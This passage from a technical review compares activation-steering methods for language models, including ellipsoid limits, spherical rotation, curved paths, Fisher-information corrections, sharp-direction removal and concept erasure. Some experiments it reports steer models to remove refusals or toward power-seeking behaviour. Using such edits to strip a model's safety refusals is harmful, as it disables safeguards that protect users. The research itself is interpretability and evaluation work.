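The gain in control is large, though fluency is slightly lower than with plain CAA. On one prompt, Gemma 2 2B under MERA, which has no limit, began a normal sentence and then broke down into fragments and repetitions of "here". Steering at a fixed strength can also fail abruptly. In a test of removing refusals from Llama 3.2 1B, raising CAA's strength from 1 to 1.5 cut the control score from 0.73 to 0.05 and raised perplexity from 5.8 to 7.6. The judge counted collapsed text as a failure, so the lower score does not mean that the model refused more.

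It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the ellipsoid. On Gemma 2 2B, the method's average strength over layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 for CAA at α = 1, so it often steered more strongly. On the refusal task, CAA at α = 1 achieved nearly the same control (0.84 on average, compared with 0.86) with lower perplexity in all six models. A fixed strength tuned separately for each task would be a stronger baseline. The ellipsoid also describes only the last tokens of prompts, while the method applies it to generated tokens too.

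### What PCA hides

The limit in step 4 applies only in the space that PCA keeps, but the method adds all of v to the activation. Activations vary least in the directions that PCA discards, so a push of a given length most easily leaves the normal range there.

For the earlier axes, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and δ = (5, 5), PCA that keeps 40% of the variance would keep essentially only the long axis. For a token at the trait-free mean, the 95% limit on that axis allows α to reach about 4.9. At that α, the token lies almost 20 standard deviations beyond the target mean on the short axis. A limit that used both axes would cap α at 1.5.

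In a real model, most of the space goes unchecked. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 240 of the 4,096 directions held half of the variance in ordinary text, so fewer than 240 would hold 40% of it. Vogels and colleagues argue that PCA keeps the classes apart if the gap between them contributes more variance than the spread within them. That may hold for some behaviours, but in the example above the classes are five standard deviations apart on an axis that PCA drops.

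Keeping every direction isn't a good alternative. Estimating so many variances takes a great deal of data, and even with a perfect estimate, a push would be hard to detect from the distance. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normally distributed activation from its own mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A push of five standard deviations adds 25 on average, which is well within that normal variation. In 10 dimensions, the average is 10 and the standard deviation 4.5, so the same push is easy to detect. This may be one reason control was best when PCA kept between 30% and 42% of the variance. However, Vogels and colleagues report only control in that comparison, and any harm from the discarded directions would be more likely to show up in fluency.

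One could also project the target activations onto the discarded part of v and measure their standard deviation there. This takes little compute, requires no inverse, and would have revealed the push of 20 standard deviations.

### Activations on a sphere

Angular and spherical methods constrain the activation's length instead of using the ellipsoid. They rotate h towards v and keep its norm r = ‖h‖ unchanged, assuming that an activation's direction represents concepts and that an unusual length makes the generated text worse. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both assumptions on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

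They first measured how much the norm varies three quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the norm's standard deviation as a percentage of its mean, averaged over ten collections of text.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
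| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |

At the last prompt token, Llama and Qwen activations lie fairly close to a sphere, unlike Gemma's. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to Gemma's extra normalisation layers. In Llama and Qwen, activation norms varied little from the middle layers on, and in every model they varied least after the final layer. The variation is much larger when all prompt tokens are pooled, because norms differ greatly between positions, especially at the first token in Llama and Qwen.

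Activations seem to encode concepts in their direction rather than their norm. Linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when Aparin and Gaintseva scaled every activation to a norm of 1. Probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This held even in Gemma, whose norms vary most.

To see why the norm still matters, let v have length 1, let c be the cosine between h and v, and let q be the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to v. Then

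h = r(cv + √(1 − c²) q)

Spherical steering raises the cosine to a chosen value γ and keeps r:

h → r(γv + √(1 − γ²) q)

Ordinary addition can reach exactly the same direction if it uses a different strength for each token,

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

but it leaves the perpendicular part alone, so the activation gets longer. A token that starts perpendicular to v grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. Spherical steering avoids this growth by shrinking everything else in the activation, by 29% at γ = 0.7.

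At small angles, Aparin and Gaintseva found little difference between the two. At large ones, addition usually gave much lower perplexity and better MMLU scores for a similar effect on the target behaviour. They then kept the direction fixed and multiplied the norm by a factor β. The figures are perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

| Target cosine γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
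|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 107 | 84 |

Rotating the activation affects perplexity far more than changing its norm does. At γ = 0.7, lengthening the activation by a fifth nearly halves the perplexity, but perplexity is still 84 times its normal level, which leaves the model useless. The average task improvement was also smaller at γ = 0.7 than at the weaker rotation of γ = 0.5, for every β.

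Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept. But later blocks normalise their input, so the next block receives the same vector whatever β is. Instead, β changes the weight of that block's output when the model adds it back to the stream. If an unnatural direction makes later blocks produce unhelpful updates, a longer activation would dilute them. That would also explain the result, but nobody has tested it.

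When every token received the same α, scaling the activations back to their original length afterwards made almost no difference. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserves length, but it raised perplexity much more at high strength. The first token may be partly responsible, because models depend on its extreme values staying constant. Its activation is hundreds of times longer than v, so a fixed addition barely turns it, while a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other. Repeating the comparison without steering the first token would test this explanation.

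### Why a fixed norm does not make directions equal

Scaling activations to the same length puts them on a sphere but does not spread them evenly over it. Rotating an activation of length r by a small angle θ (in radians) moves it by about rθ. If r = 100, a rotation of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) moves the activation about 5 units, which is half a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but five standard deviations in a direction where it is 1. Using a single angle for spherical steering therefore has the same problem as using a single α for addition.

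Aparin and Gaintseva have some direct evidence that the effect of rotating activations by a given angle depends on the direction of rotation. They took spherically steered activations and, keeping the norm and the cosine with v fixed, rotated the rest of each activation by 0.2 radians towards another direction. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when that direction was random, and by 32% to 43% when it was a principal component of the activations.

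Mahalanobis distance doesn't explain this result either. Principal components have high variance, so a step along them covers fewer standard deviations than a step of the same size in a random direction and should do less damage, but here it did more. The evidence is limited, since each average covers only two combinations of model and dataset. Still, it suggests that a step can stay within the usual range and do damage because the later layers respond strongly to that direction.

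### Curved and clustered activations

An ellipsoid can misrepresent where activations lie even if it is estimated perfectly. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. Their mean is the centre and their covariance is half the identity, so they are isotropic in the strict sense. The Mahalanobis distance is √2 for every activation and 0 at the centre. A method that stays within the ellipsoid would therefore treat the centre as the most typical point, although no activations lie there.

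Activations for days of the week do form such a loop. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its layer-28 activations for each correct answer. The averages for weekdays and months formed loops in calendar order, and those for letters and ages formed open curves. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each set of averages, then moved an activation from one average to another in 50 steps, in a straight line or along the curve.

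Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths unrelated tokens became more probable than any single answer in the set. To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention, added up along the path:

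| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve is better than the straight line by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Both paths start and end at the same points, so the curve improves only the points in between. A straight line is enough to steer the answer to "Friday" if it goes all the way to the average activation for Friday. The curve matters when steering stops partway, which can easily happen when the strength is chosen by trial and error. Fitting the curve also requires labelled intermediate values in a known order, which weekdays have and a trait like sycophancy does not.

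Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, look for curvature without such labels. They train neural networks to compress the activations for a concept into a few coordinates, then compare the length of the shortest path between two activations under the learned geometry with the straight-line distance in those coordinates. The ratio often differed greatly from 1, and they take this to rule out flat geometry. But the ratio does not distinguish curvature from ordinary anisotropy. If a flat cloud of activations varies more in some directions than in others, and the coordinates have equal variance, the ratio will differ from 1 and vary from pair to pair even though every shortest path is straight.

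They also clustered the activations without the trait and computed a separate difference in means for each cluster. These local vectors pointed in quite different directions from the overall δ. Some of this variation would appear even if the activations formed a single round cloud. A cluster's trait-free activations lie to one side of the cloud, and their partners with the trait usually lie closer to the middle, so the cluster's difference in means points partly towards the middle.

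The steering results don't depend on these diagnostics. Curveball steering uses polynomial kernel PCA of degree 2 or 3 to map activations into a space of products of their coordinates. It takes a straight step there and maps the result back to an approximate activation, so the path in the original space can bend. The table compares it with a straight step in the original space along the difference in means. The first four rows show the rise in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, and the last four show the rise in a judge's rating out of 100.

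| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B: curved | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
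| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved path did better than the straight push in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. In open-ended text, it did better in three of eight and tied in one, and it did much worse on humour and rudeness in Llama. The straight push moved Phi's multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points, perhaps because it was too weak rather than in the wrong direction. Raval and colleagues also found that equal steps in the kernel space have different lengths in the original space. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving each activation its own strength, as In-Distribution Steering does with a straight push. Comparing the two methods would show how much the curve itself adds.

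## Why equal steps in activation space have unequal effects on the output

The covariance Σ describes how much activations vary in each direction, and the output-sensitivity matrix G describes how much the model's predictions change when activations move in each direction. Either matrix can be isotropic when the other is not.

Σ depends on the texts and on the layers before the point of measurement, while G depends on the layers after it and on the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. Replacing that matrix would therefore change G but not Σ. If activations were measured on a narrower set of texts, Σ would change, but the model would still respond the same way to a step from any particular activation.

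Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1), so the standard deviations are 10 on the long axis and 1 on the short one. The table gives the effect sᵀGs of four steps in three possible models.

| G | Length 1, long axis | Length 1, short axis | One standard deviation, long axis | One standard deviation, short axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| diag(1, 100) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| diag(100, 1) | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

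Steps of equal raw length have equal effects only when G = diag(1, 1), and steps of equal Mahalanobis length have equal effects only when G = diag(1, 100). When G = diag(100, 1), the model is most sensitive along the direction in which its activations vary most. Aparin and Gaintseva found that rotations towards principal components did more damage than rotations towards random directions, which suggests something like this last case. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity are mostly not the ones that most affect predictions.

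### The output cost of a small step

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far a prediction has moved. If p is the original distribution over next tokens and p′ is the new one, the KL divergence is the average of log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from p. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Write z for the activation after the last layer and t_y for the row of the output matrix that scores token y. The softmax gives

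log p(y) = t_yᵀz − A(z), where A(z) = log Σ_y exp(t_yᵀz)

(Σ_y is an ordinary sum.) If z changes by Δ, the KL divergence works out as

KL = A(z + Δ) − A(z) − ∇A(z)ᵀΔ

The first-order terms cancel, so for a small change only the second derivative of A matters:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where H = Cov_p(t_y)

H is the covariance of the output rows when one draws tokens from the current prediction, and statisticians call it the Fisher information. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry this cost back to an earlier layer. A small step s in h changes z by about Js, where the Jacobian J holds the derivatives of z with respect to h. Substituting Δ = Js gives

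KL ≈ ½ sᵀGs, where G = JᵀHJ

If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then H = p(1 − p)(t₁ − t₂)(t₁ − t₂)ᵀ. To second order, a step in z changes the prediction only through its component along t₁ − t₂, the direction that separates the two tokens. This effect shrinks as the model becomes more confident, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. With K plausible tokens, H and G each have at most K − 1 directions that affect the prediction.

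G therefore changes from one token to the next, while Σ is shared by a whole class of activations. When the same steering vector is added at every position, G is different at each one.

### The cheapest push for a fixed change

Suppose a probe β scores a concept at the last layer. Its gradient at the earlier layer is q = Jᵀβ, the direction in which the score rises fastest per unit of length. The minimisation that gave δ under Mahalanobis cost, with G in place of Σ⁻¹ and q in place of w, gives the push that raises the score by a fixed amount c while moving the predictions as little as possible:

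s ∝ G⁻¹q

If some directions have no effect, G has no inverse, so Wang and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to G before inverting it.

Let G = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1) and c = 0.1. A push along q is (0.05, 0.05), and its KL divergence is 0.126. Among pushes with the same dot product with q, the one with the smallest KL divergence is about (0.001, 0.099). It is longer, but its divergence is only 0.005 because nearly all of it lies on the axis where the model is less sensitive. The ratio between the two divergences is 25.5, the maximum for a condition number of κ = 100. In general, the maximum is (1 + κ)²/(4κ). The ratio is 1 if q lies along an eigenvector of G, however large κ is.

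Steering along q is thus optimal for every concept only if G is isotropic. Steering along the difference in means, δ, can be optimal even when G is not isotropic, provided that G is proportional to Σ⁻¹ and the later layers read the trait along Σ⁻¹δ. Wang and colleagues trace the failures of contrastive activation addition (CAA) and similar methods to an assumption that activation space is flat. Their theorem supports that diagnosis for a step along q, but judging a step along δ requires comparing δ directly with G⁻¹q.

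Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare steering vectors. Among vectors that change the score equally, each changes the next-token distribution by ½ eᵀGe more than the vector that changes it least, where e is the difference between the two vectors. This extra change is nearly zero when e lies in a direction where G is nearly zero, so two vectors can be almost perpendicular and have much the same effect on the next token.

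### Steering at the output layer

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) had already solved the problem for the last layer, where J is the identity, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They point out that an activation is a point in the space, while a probe is a rule that scores each point. Adding a probe's weights to an activation therefore treats the rule as a displacement, which is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean.

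Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe to the average output row instead. Let φ(z) be the mean of t_y under the current prediction. For a chosen strength τ, dual steering finds the activation z′ with

φ(z′) = φ(z) + τβ

The derivative of φ is H, so a small dual step is proportional to H⁻¹β. Park and colleagues prove that, for steps of any size, z′ has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction among all activations with the same probe score, if a minimum exists.

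The proof gives a stronger result if the concept can change independently of everything else in the prediction. For example, when a model is about to continue "He is my", changing the concept from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. When the distribution factorises in this way, a given change to the concept contributes a fixed amount to the total KL divergence, so minimising the total also minimises the change to everything else.

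Park and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B's continuation of a sentence ending in "to build and" from base-form verbs to third-person ones. Partway through the steering, adding the probe vector moved a good deal of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In an image-retrieval model, steering from cat to dog with the probe vector temporarily made a picture of both animals the top result.

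The mismatch does not affect δ, which Park and colleagues, like Yao and colleagues, treat as a displacement between activations.

### FishBack at earlier layers

Engineers usually steer at layers before the last one, and Wang and colleagues extended the method to those layers. They computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, they approximated G using the 1,000 most probable tokens and kept a 50-dimensional subspace estimated by random sampling.

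| Model | Layer | Effective rank of G (median) | Share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16, 24 | 4.3 to 5.6 | 0.10% to 0.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18, 27 | 3.2 to 6.1 | 0.08% to 0.15% |

These predictions depend on a small fraction of the available directions. The contrast between the small model and the large ones is less certain, because a 50-dimensional approximation cannot give an effective rank above 50, so it would have missed the values at GPT-2's layers 9 and 11.

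The choice of prompts probably lowers all of these figures too. Wang and colleagues kept a position only if the model's three most probable tokens all belonged to the verb pairs under study and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. When a prediction is concentrated on so few tokens, few directions have much effect on it. Ordinary text, where many continuations are plausible, could give higher ranks.

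The steering test used three concepts, each a verb inflection ("run" to "runs", "running" or "ran"). Wang and colleagues used each method to bring the probability of the inflected form, relative to the plain one, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each target, they measured the KL divergence over all the other tokens. The table gives each method's divergence divided by FishBack's, so a figure above 1 favours FishBack. For the two larger models, the table covers only the early and middle layers.

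| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (probes on attention heads) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT (a trained edit) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (a fitted affine map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five baselines in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

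These are medians, and cases vary widely. On GPT-2 Small, CAA did less off-target damage than FishBack in 31% of cases.

The comparison with the identity matrix is the most informative about isotropy. FishBack recomputes its direction for every prompt and step, while CAA uses one vector throughout, which may explain some of FishBack's lead over CAA. The version with the identity matrix also recomputes its direction, so comparing it with FishBack isolates the effect of the matrix. Changing only the matrix reduced off-target divergence by a modest factor of 1.30 in the small model. The theoretical maximum for that factor is in the millions, because the condition numbers are above 10⁷.

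On Qwen, CAA did better against FishBack (1.77) than the identity version did (2.45). The two figures cover different cases, since each comparison includes only cases that both methods completed, and the identity version reached just 23% to 36% of its targets on that model. Even so, they don't support treating δ as a step that assumes G = I.

Wang and colleagues also did not apply exactly G⁻¹q. To guarantee progress, they fixed the cosine between each step and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. In the larger models, the direction they had solved for had a median cosine with q of 0.68 to 0.87, so the applied step turned further away from q than their solution called for. The results show that turning in this direction helps, but they do not test the optimum.

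The correction needs the Jacobian at these earlier layers. Replacing G with the output-layer matrix H, which leaves the Jacobian out, raised off-target divergence to 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times on Qwen. Too few Llama cases were completed to tell whether the same holds there.

### Why the gain fades in deep layers

FishBack's advantage nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. Wang and colleagues tested each combination of concept, layer and competing method separately. In Llama, FishBack was significantly better in 15 of 17 combinations at layer 8, but in only 1 of 18 at layer 24. In Qwen, the count fell from 18 of 18 at layer 18 to 2 of 18 at layer 27.

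They attribute this to a flatter G, whose condition number fell by a factor of 3 in Llama and 40 in Qwen between the early and deep layers. The explanation fits Qwen better than Llama. Llama's condition number was nearly the same at layer 16 (4,000) and layer 24 (3,900), yet 10 of 18 combinations were significant at layer 16 and almost none were at layer 24. A condition number of 3,900 still permits a gain of nearly a thousandfold.

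The other part of their account, that the gain depends on how q spreads over the eigenvectors of G, is more convincing. A rough measure of this spread predicted the gain for individual cases in the deep layers, with rank correlations of 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. In the early layers the correlation was close to zero. At GPT-2's last tested layer it was negative (−0.41, from 28 cases), which Wang and colleagues do not explain.

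The argument for testing only three concepts is that the theorem covers any direction q. In the quadratic approximation, the theorem guarantees that, for the same change in the concept, steering along G⁻¹q changes the output distribution no more than steering along q. But the size of the difference has to be measured, and verb inflections are an unusually easy case because the target is a single token and the vocabulary divides neatly into relevant and irrelevant words. Sycophancy has no single target token, and its effects appear over whole paragraphs.

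The derivation's assumption of small steps seems to be less of a limitation. In an artificial softmax model, Wang and colleagues took steps 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which they could guarantee the quadratic approximation. The predicted direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true optimum.

### Removing the most sensitive directions

One can also delete the part of a steering vector that lies in the directions where the model is most sensitive, instead of dividing by G. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) tested this on CAA vectors for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three layers for each model and task.

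For each task they chose a token that signals the target behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and took the loss −log p(target token). The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over prompts. It splits into two parts:

steering Hessian = α² × (average of G over prompts + a term for the curvature of the later layers)

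Azizi and colleagues expect the part with G to dominate. They call the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues sharp directions, and remove the top 15:

v_cleaned = v − PPᵀv

where the columns of P are the 15 sharp directions. The condition number ranged from 50 to 3,727 over the 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The Hessian is clearly anisotropic, but the numbers themselves mean little, because they depend on how long the algorithm runs. In one setting the condition number rose from 766 after 20 iterations to 1,488 after 80, as the algorithm found smaller eigenvalues. The top 15 directions are much more stable.

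Only 1% to 5% of a CAA vector's squared length lay in the sharp directions, so removing that part left a vector whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97. That share is still larger than the roughly 0.4% a random vector would have in any 15 directions.

In open-ended generation, the cleaned vector did better than the original vector in all 25 settings tested. Unsteered Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. CAA should have raised this rate but lowered it to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. For Llama, the rate was 62% unsteered, 24–52% with CAA, and 74–76% with the cleaned vector. On one layer of Mistral, a sentiment score that runs from −1 to 1 rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

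The samples are small, with 20 pairs for each CAA vector, 12 prompts for each Hessian and 50 completions for each generation score. With 50 completions, a refusal rate near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the largest differences. The sycophancy differences were smaller, but they kept their sign in all ten settings when Azizi and colleagues repeated the measurements with 200 completions. In that repeat, they ranged from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1.

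A more serious concern is that some of the benefit of cleaning could come from weaker steering. The generation tests used steering strengths of α = 3 for sentiment and sycophancy and α = 5 for refusal. On Llama at α = 3, CAA moved the next-token predictions by a KL divergence of about 19, which corresponds to typical probability ratios above a hundred million. A vector that disrupts the model this badly is easy to improve on, and cleaning reduced the divergence by a factor of 3 to 4.

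Other results in the same paper support this. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, unsteered Qwen wrongly refused 4% of the time. At α = 1, the rate was 16% with CAA and 11% with the cleaned vector, a small difference. At α = 2, CAA produced complete refusals on 53% of these prompts, compared with 6% for the cleaned vector. A fair test would lower α for the CAA vector until both vectors changed the predictions equally, and then compare behaviour.

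### Whether sharp directions reverse behaviour

Azizi and colleagues also conclude that steering along the sharp directions reverses the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations, with anti-steering rates of 53% to 100%. Their measure does not support this. For each prompt they compute

P(target token) − P(opposite token)

after steering, and count the prompt as anti-steered if the result is negative. They do not subtract the same quantity without steering. If the difference is −0.5 before steering and −0.1 after, the vector has worked as intended, but the prompt still counts against it. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, measured how the answer changes with α.

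Random vectors had anti-steering rates of 60% to 86% in most combinations, although a random vector should not systematically favour either token. Of the 36 rates for sharp directions, 17 are above that range, 18 are within it and one is below. Many sharp directions may actually steer away from the target, especially for refusal in Llama, where every layer had a rate of 100%. But many of the other rates could reflect only the model's preference before steering.

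Azizi and colleagues also rescaled the sharp component to the full vector's length, which made it far larger in the test than it is in a CAA vector. Its length grew by a factor of 10 if it started with 1% of the vector's squared length, or about 4.5 if it started with 5%.

In one control, for the sentiment task at one layer of Qwen, they compared the 15 sharp directions with the top 15 principal components of activations on Wikipedia text. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, compared with about 0.055 for random subspaces of this size, so in this setting the directions of greatest variance were almost unrelated to those of greatest sensitivity. Removing the principal components from the steering vector made steering worse, while removing the sharp directions did not.

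### Why isotropic random vectors are weak controls

Random vectors of equal raw length are still a common control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, drawn from an isotropic normal distribution. Such vectors may do more damage than a fair control would, because they can move activations further from the normal range than δ does. Low-rank sensitivity biases the comparison the other way by reducing the damage they do.

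Suppose the model responds equally to 5 of 4,096 directions and not at all to the rest. An isotropic random vector has on average 0.12% of its squared length in those five. A vector of the same length with 1% there will move the predictions about eight times as much, measured by KL divergence, even if it has nothing to do with the trait being steered. Drawing more random vectors does not correct for this. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, one standardised effect varied only between 4.84 and 5.06 over the five draws, as expected when every draw spreads its length over thousands of directions.

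In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) measured how the effect of a step depends on its direction, using 2 million tokens of web text. They moved layer-6 activations of GPT-2 Small in various directions, over lengths from 0 to 101, and recorded the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. As a fairer baseline than isotropic directions, they used the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real ones. On average, these covariance-matched directions changed the predictions more than isotropic ones of equal length. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched directions.

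Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had earlier used a baseline that pushed each activation towards a random artificial one. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so moving along it partly erases the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this erasure alone made the effect on the output larger.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Wes Gurnee found that its errors changed GPT-2's predictions much more than isotropic random errors of the same length, and called them pathological. Most of the excess disappeared when the errors were compared with covariance-matched directions, a better baseline, although the match varied by layer. The autoencoder's errors had looked exceptional because isotropic errors have unusually little effect on the predictions.

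For small steps of equal length, the average effect on the output is proportional to tr G / d for isotropic directions and roughly to tr(GΣ) / tr Σ for covariance-matched ones. If G were proportional to Σ⁻¹, the isotropic steps would have at least as large an average effect. Lee and Heimersheim found that they had a smaller one, so GPT-2 Small at this layer tends to be more sensitive in directions where its activations vary more. This is evidence against G being proportional to Σ⁻¹, the one case in which whitening would make both variance and sensitivity isotropic. The finding is compatible with the small overlap in Qwen, because an average over all directions can differ from a comparison of the top 15.

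Covariance does not capture everything that makes a perturbation realistic. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2's predictions stay nearly constant within a short distance of real activations, but found no such plateaus around synthetic activations built from sparse autoencoder directions.

Steering studies have begun to use stronger controls. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering vector with isotropic directions, directions inside the top eight principal components, and an average of the pair differences after randomly flipping the sign of each. The sign-flipped average keeps the structure of the data but can still point partly along δ. If the original differences have a directional agreement of 0.5, at least a quarter of the sign-flipped average's expected squared length lies along δ, with a random sign. A steering vector may therefore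 fail to outperform this control because the control contains part of the same vector.

The most direct remedy is to match directions by their effect on the output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) rescales random directions until they disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector does. Over 109 settings, CAA moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while controls matched by length, by shuffled labels or by output disturbance all averaged near zero. Directions that are as likely to lower the behaviour as to raise it would average near zero anyway, so the spread of the controls matters more, and 20 directions per control give only a rough estimate of it. The result is still good evidence that CAA's effect is not just a by-product of disturbing the model.

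### One direction, four behaviours

All of these corrections treat the model's response as a quadratic with a fixed G, at least over a single step. The predicted effect on the output of adding αv is then ½α²vᵀGv, so doubling α quadruples it. The formula cannot represent a change in the kind of behaviour as the vector gets longer.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing responses with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

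A mild version of this could happen even if every token's score changed linearly. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 + 2α and −4 + 4α. The first has the highest score at α = 0, the second at α = 2 and the third at α = 4. But as α grew, the odds between any two tokens would move in only one direction. Such a mechanism seems unlikely to produce four separate behaviours over whole responses, and Hewitt concludes that the network processes these directions in a highly nonlinear way.

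Ordinary steering vectors may not behave like this, because Hewitt optimised these vectors to produce the effect, and a difference in means is not optimised for it. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a natural steering vector, and that vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better than differences in means. The experiments prove that such directions exist but don't show how common they are, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. A test at one strength is therefore safest treated as weak evidence about the effect at another. Recomputing G along the way, as FishBack does on GPT-2 Small, measures how sensitive the output is at each point but cannot predict what a longer push will do.

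## Whitening and other corrections that use the covariance

Corrections based on the covariance Σ are easy to try because measuring Σ takes only a sample of activations, without the derivatives through the rest of the model needed to measure the output-sensitivity matrix G. These corrections clearly help with erasing a trait from activations, but the results so far for pushing activations towards a trait are mixed and often negative.

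### Erasing a trait

Researchers erase a trait from a model's activations to test whether the model relies on it, or to stop a classifier from using it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) requires that, after the edit, no linear classifier predict the trait better than one that ignores the activation. The paper proves that an edit meets this strict standard exactly when it leaves all classes with the same mean. For two classes, that means removing δ.

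Suppose the edit subtracts the overall mean from each activation, multiplies the result by a matrix P, and adds the mean back. The condition is then Pδ = 0, which many matrices satisfy. The simplest is the orthogonal projection

P = I − δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

which deletes whatever an activation has along δ. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead uses the P that satisfies the condition while moving the activations as little as possible on average:

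P = I − W⁺P_{WΣxz}W

Here W whitens the whole cloud, Σxz holds the covariances between activations and labels, P_{WΣxz} projects orthogonally onto the columns of WΣxz, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. In other words, the method whitens an activation, finds the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to ordinary coordinates and subtracts it. With two classes, the columns of Σxz are parallel to δ, and the formula reduces to

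P = I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ), where w = Σ_all⁻¹δ

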